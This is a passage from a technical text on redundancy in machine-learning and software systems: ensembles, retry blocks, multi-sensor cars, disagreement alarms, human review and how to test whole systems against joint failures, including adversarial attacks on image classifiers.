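Lower agreement does not prove that robust networks share fewer errors, because robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose two standard networks are each wrong on 20% of pictures and both wrong on 12%, while two robust networks are each wrong on 40% and both wrong on 28%. If each pair gives the same wrong label in half of its joint failures, the standard pair agrees on 78% of pictures and the robust pair on 62%. But when one network is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time in the standard pair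 and 70% of the time in the robust pair.

The most direct evidence for a trade-off is the strong transfer of attacks that Awad and colleagues found between adversarially trained networks, but such networks don't necessarily make a worse ensemble. Suppose an attack fools one standard network 90% of the time and also fools a second in 30% of those cases. Both then fail 27% of the time. If adversarial training changes these rates to 40% and 70%, both fail 28% of the time, so the greater overlap cancels the benefit. If the overlap rises only to 50%, both fail 20% of the time. To find out whether adversarial training helps, designers have to measure both how often an attack fools the first network and how often it then fools the second.

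### Retrying on a slightly changed input

Redundancy can come from the inputs instead of the models. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) presents data diversity, an approach Knight developed with Paul Ammann. Many programs fail only in unusual cases, so a slightly different input with the same meaning may give the right output. In a retry block, the program runs once, and if its output fails a check, it runs again on a slightly changed input. Alternatively, several copies of the program run on slightly different inputs and vote.

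Ammann and Knight tested retry blocks on seven faults from the missile-defence programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment. They moved every radar point a small distance in a random direction before each retry. The coordinates ranged from −40 to 40. The table shows what share of each fault's failures would remain after up to three retries.

| Distance moved | Four of the faults | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
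|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 29% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 7% | 75% |

(A, B and C are faults 7.1, 9.1 and 6.2 in the original numbering.)

A failure region is a set of neighbouring inputs on which a program fails. Retrying with a slightly changed input helps more when this region is small, because the change more easily moves the input out of it. Fault C's region was large enough to map by changing coordinates in steps of 0.2. Mapping the region of one fault that retries eliminated required steps of 0.000001.

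Let Q be the probability that the program fails again on a changed input, given that it failed on the original. Q varies from one failing input to another. If the program's original failure probability is p, its failure probability after n retries is p × E[Qⁿ]. As with the difficulty function, variation makes redundancy less effective. At a distance of 0.01, one retry leaves 59% of fault A's failures. If Q were the same for every failing input, two retries would leave 35% (0.59²), but they leave 43% because the inputs that still fail after one retry tend to have a high Q.

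These figures assume a perfect check that detects every wrong output. An image classifier usually has no such check, so its designers would have to run copies on slightly different versions of the picture and combine their outputs by vote. Voting could help if a photograph is only just on the wrong side of a decision boundary. It would help much less with a snowy sign, because the snow remains when the picture shifts by a few pixels. Cropping would probably not have helped ResNet-50 much on ImageNet-A either, since that dataset includes only pictures that the model misread in all ten crops. Attackers can also design perturbations that still work after slight rotations and shifts.

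### Separate views and different kinds of sensor

Images from separate cameras differ more than slightly altered copies of one picture. Nagao and Machida placed five cameras 0.3 metres apart, and using all five halved the rate of shared errors. But combining the detections lowered mean average precision, from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 with five under the most inclusive voting rule. One reason is that they scored every camera against what was visible from the centre, although the side cameras had a different view.

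Knight describes an earlier proposal to give two versions of a program data from slightly different times. A car could compare pictures taken a moment apart. This would help with a brief reflection, or when a passing lorry partly hides a sign, but not with fog that lasts an hour.

Using sensors that measure different physical signals can help when a condition affects one signal but not another. A camera records visible light, lidar measures the reflections of its own laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. However, some conditions affect more than one of these sensors.

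| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Impaired | Works | Works |
| Low sun | Impaired | Mostly works | Works |
| Dense fog or heavy snowfall | Impaired | Impaired | Mostly works |
| Thick ice or mud over the sensors | Impaired | Impaired | Often impaired |

Suppose the weather is foggy 1% of the time. In fog, the camera misses an obstacle with probability 0.8, lidar with probability 0.5 and radar with probability 0.05. In clear weather, each sensor misses it with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the camera and lidar both miss the obstacle 0.41% of the time, while the camera and radar both miss it 0.05% of the time. Adding radar to the camera helps more than adding lidar because fog affects radar less. On a road that is always foggy, the camera and lidar both miss the obstacle 40% of the time, and the camera and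 radar both miss it 4% of the time.

A different sensor is a backup only if it can do the same task. Radar can detect a stopped lorry, but it can't read the number on a speed-limit sign. A digital map is a better backup for that task. The map can be out of date, but snow or stickers on the sign don't change it. The sensors also lose some of their independence if a single model processes all their signals, because that model can have weaknesses too.

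### What disagreement alarms miss

Using different models and sensors may make an error detectable even when it doesn't prevent the error. A disagreement alarm goes off when two models give different answers, so it cannot reveal an error that both models make in the same way.

The earlier example of classifiers A and B, which labelled the same 1,000 photographs, shows how much this matters.

| What the two classifiers do | Photographs | Alarm? |
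|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 740 | No |
| One is right and one is wrong | 170 | Yes |
| Both are wrong, with different labels | 27 | Yes |
| Both are wrong, with the same label | 63 | No |

The alarm goes off for 197 photographs but reveals only 27 of the 90 joint failures. When there is no alarm, the shared label is wrong 7.8% of the time (63 of 803). That is lower than B's 15% error rate, so agreement is useful evidence that a label is correct.

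A disagreement alarm is almost useless if the models have all learned the same misleading fact, as in the tests with five-legged animals. An attacker can cause the same failure with a perturbation that makes all the models output one chosen wrong label.

Object detectors can also all miss the same object, leaving no disagreement to trigger an alarm. In Nagao and Machida's system with five detectors, at least one detector erred on 37.2% of objects and all of them erred on 4.4%. An alarm that went off whenever the detectors differed would therefore go off for about 33% of objects, compared with about 18% with two detectors. Adding detectors exposes more errors but also produces more alarms to deal with.

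The same problem arises when developers use several versions of a program to test one another. In Knight's report, Susan Brilliant and Knight point out that such a comparison never reveals a fault that makes every version give the same wrong output, which voting cannot correct either. But in the Knight and Leveson programs, two faults that produced the same wrong output on some inputs usually caused separate failures on others. An alarm that misses a shared failure may therefore still reveal the underlying fault on a different input, if the developers investigate the alarm.

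### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can also help estimate models' accuracy in new surroundings when nobody has the correct answers. Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracies before and after a natural shift, plotted against each other, often lie close to a line. In 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues reported that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree before and after the shift often follow nearly the same line, a pattern they called agreement on the line.

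Suppose three pairs of models agree on 88%, 92% and 96% of familiar photographs. After the weather changes, they agree on 68%, 76% and 84% of the new ones. These points lie on a line, with each percentage point lost on familiar photographs matching two lost on the new ones. By the same line, a model that was right on 94% of familiar photographs should be right on about 80% of the new ones. (Baek and colleagues first transform the percentages, which makes the pattern more nearly linear.) The testers need labels only for the familiar photographs.

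The method relies on a pattern in how models respond to natural shifts, but the pattern does not hold for every shift. Baek and colleagues found that when the agreement rates do not lie on a line, the accuracies usually don't either, so testers have some warning that the method may not work.

An attacker can make two models agree more often while making both less accurate. Suppose the models agree on 76% of photographs and each is right on 80%. An attacker then replaces a random tenth of the photographs with altered ones to which both models give the same wrong label. Agreement rises to 78.4%, while each model's accuracy falls to 72%. A method that estimates accuracy from agreement would therefore report an improvement.

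### Abstention and human review

When a system detects disagreement, it can abstain, meaning it gives no answer, and switch to a fallback such as slowing down or asking a person. This works only if the fallback is safe. A car can often slow down before an unclear sign, but stopping suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger.

Systems can also abstain when a model's confidence is low, but this adds little protection if the models are confidently wrong. On the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O, the confidence of most older classifiers was about as informative as a random number. An attacker can also choose a perturbation that produces high confidence in the wrong label.

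In the example with 1,000 photographs, suppose a person reviews all 197 disagreements and labels 95% of them correctly. About ten errors remain among these photographs, along with the 63 that caused no alarm, for a total error rate of 7.3%. Even a perfect reviewer could only reduce the rate to 6.3%, because the reviewer never sees the photographs to which the classifiers give the same wrong label.

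Checking a random sample of the answers on which the models agree can reveal a shared weakness, though usually too late to correct the particular errors. If 7.8% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one error. Sampling works poorly for rare failures, because a small sample would probably contain none.

Human reviewers are useful when an input is easy for people but hard for the models, as with the altered pictures in the CounterCount study. But if a sign is completely covered, a person looking at the same camera picture has no more information about it than the models do.

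Some altered images also influence people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and found that perturbations designed to fool several image classifiers also made people choose the wrong label more often. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues asked people, without a strict time limit, which of two altered pictures looked more like a certain object, such as a cat, when neither picture showed one. People chose the picture the researchers had altered towards "cat" more often than they would by chance.

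Adversarial images affect people much less than they affect classifiers. A slight bias when people compare two pictures does not mean they would mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Still, human judgement is not completely independent of the models' errors, especially if reviewers have to decide quickly.

### Testing the complete system

These defences work against different causes of failure, so a single test cannot show how well a system resists joint failure. Testers can measure this resistance separately on four kinds of input.

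| Kind of input | How testers can obtain it | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Draw inputs at random from normal use | How often failures occur in normal use |
| Shifted | Collect inputs from new places, seasons or equipment | How failures change when the surroundings change |
| Selected | Keep unaltered inputs that other models get wrong | Whether hard inputs defeat several models |
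| Attacked | Search for changes that defeat the system | Whether an attacker with stated abilities can cause a joint failure |

A suitable procedure has five steps:

1. Define what counts as a failure of the complete system. For the car, one definition is acting on a wrong label without an alarm. Unnecessary stops need a separate count.
2. Run every model on the same inputs and record each answer.
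3. For each kind of input, report each model's failure rate, how often all the models fail, how often a shared wrong answer wins the vote, and how often the alarm goes off.
4. Compare the system with its best single model on the same inputs. The vote of fifteen models on Colombian law was less accurate than the best of them, and on hard inputs a vote can do worse than a typical member.
5. Attack the complete system, including the voting rule, the alarm and any changes that it makes to its inputs.

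Testers can avoid biased results on selected inputs by selecting them with models outside the system, or by selecting them with each member in turn and reporting results only for the other members.

The attack in the last step should try to make enough models give the same wrong label to win the vote without setting off an alarm. Testers who know all the models can calculate one perturbation from the models' combined loss, using many small steps. They should also check that the attack succeeds more often when they allow a larger perturbation. If it doesn't, as with the weighted soft vote on traffic signs, the attack may be poorly suited to the system. To imitate an outsider, testers can use substitute models and limit the number of attempts.

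Attackers may also want to trigger the alarm. If a cheap sticker makes the classifiers disagree, the car may slow down at every sign that has one, even though it never acts on a wrong label. A test that counts only wrong labels would record this attack as a success for the defence.

If testers see no joint failures in n independent ordinary or shifted inputs, they can be 95% confident that the true joint failure rate for such inputs is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 independent photographs without a joint failure support a claim that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Thousands of pictures from one snowstorm support a much weaker claim, because they are not independent. The limit does not apply to attacks, because the next attacker may use a better method.
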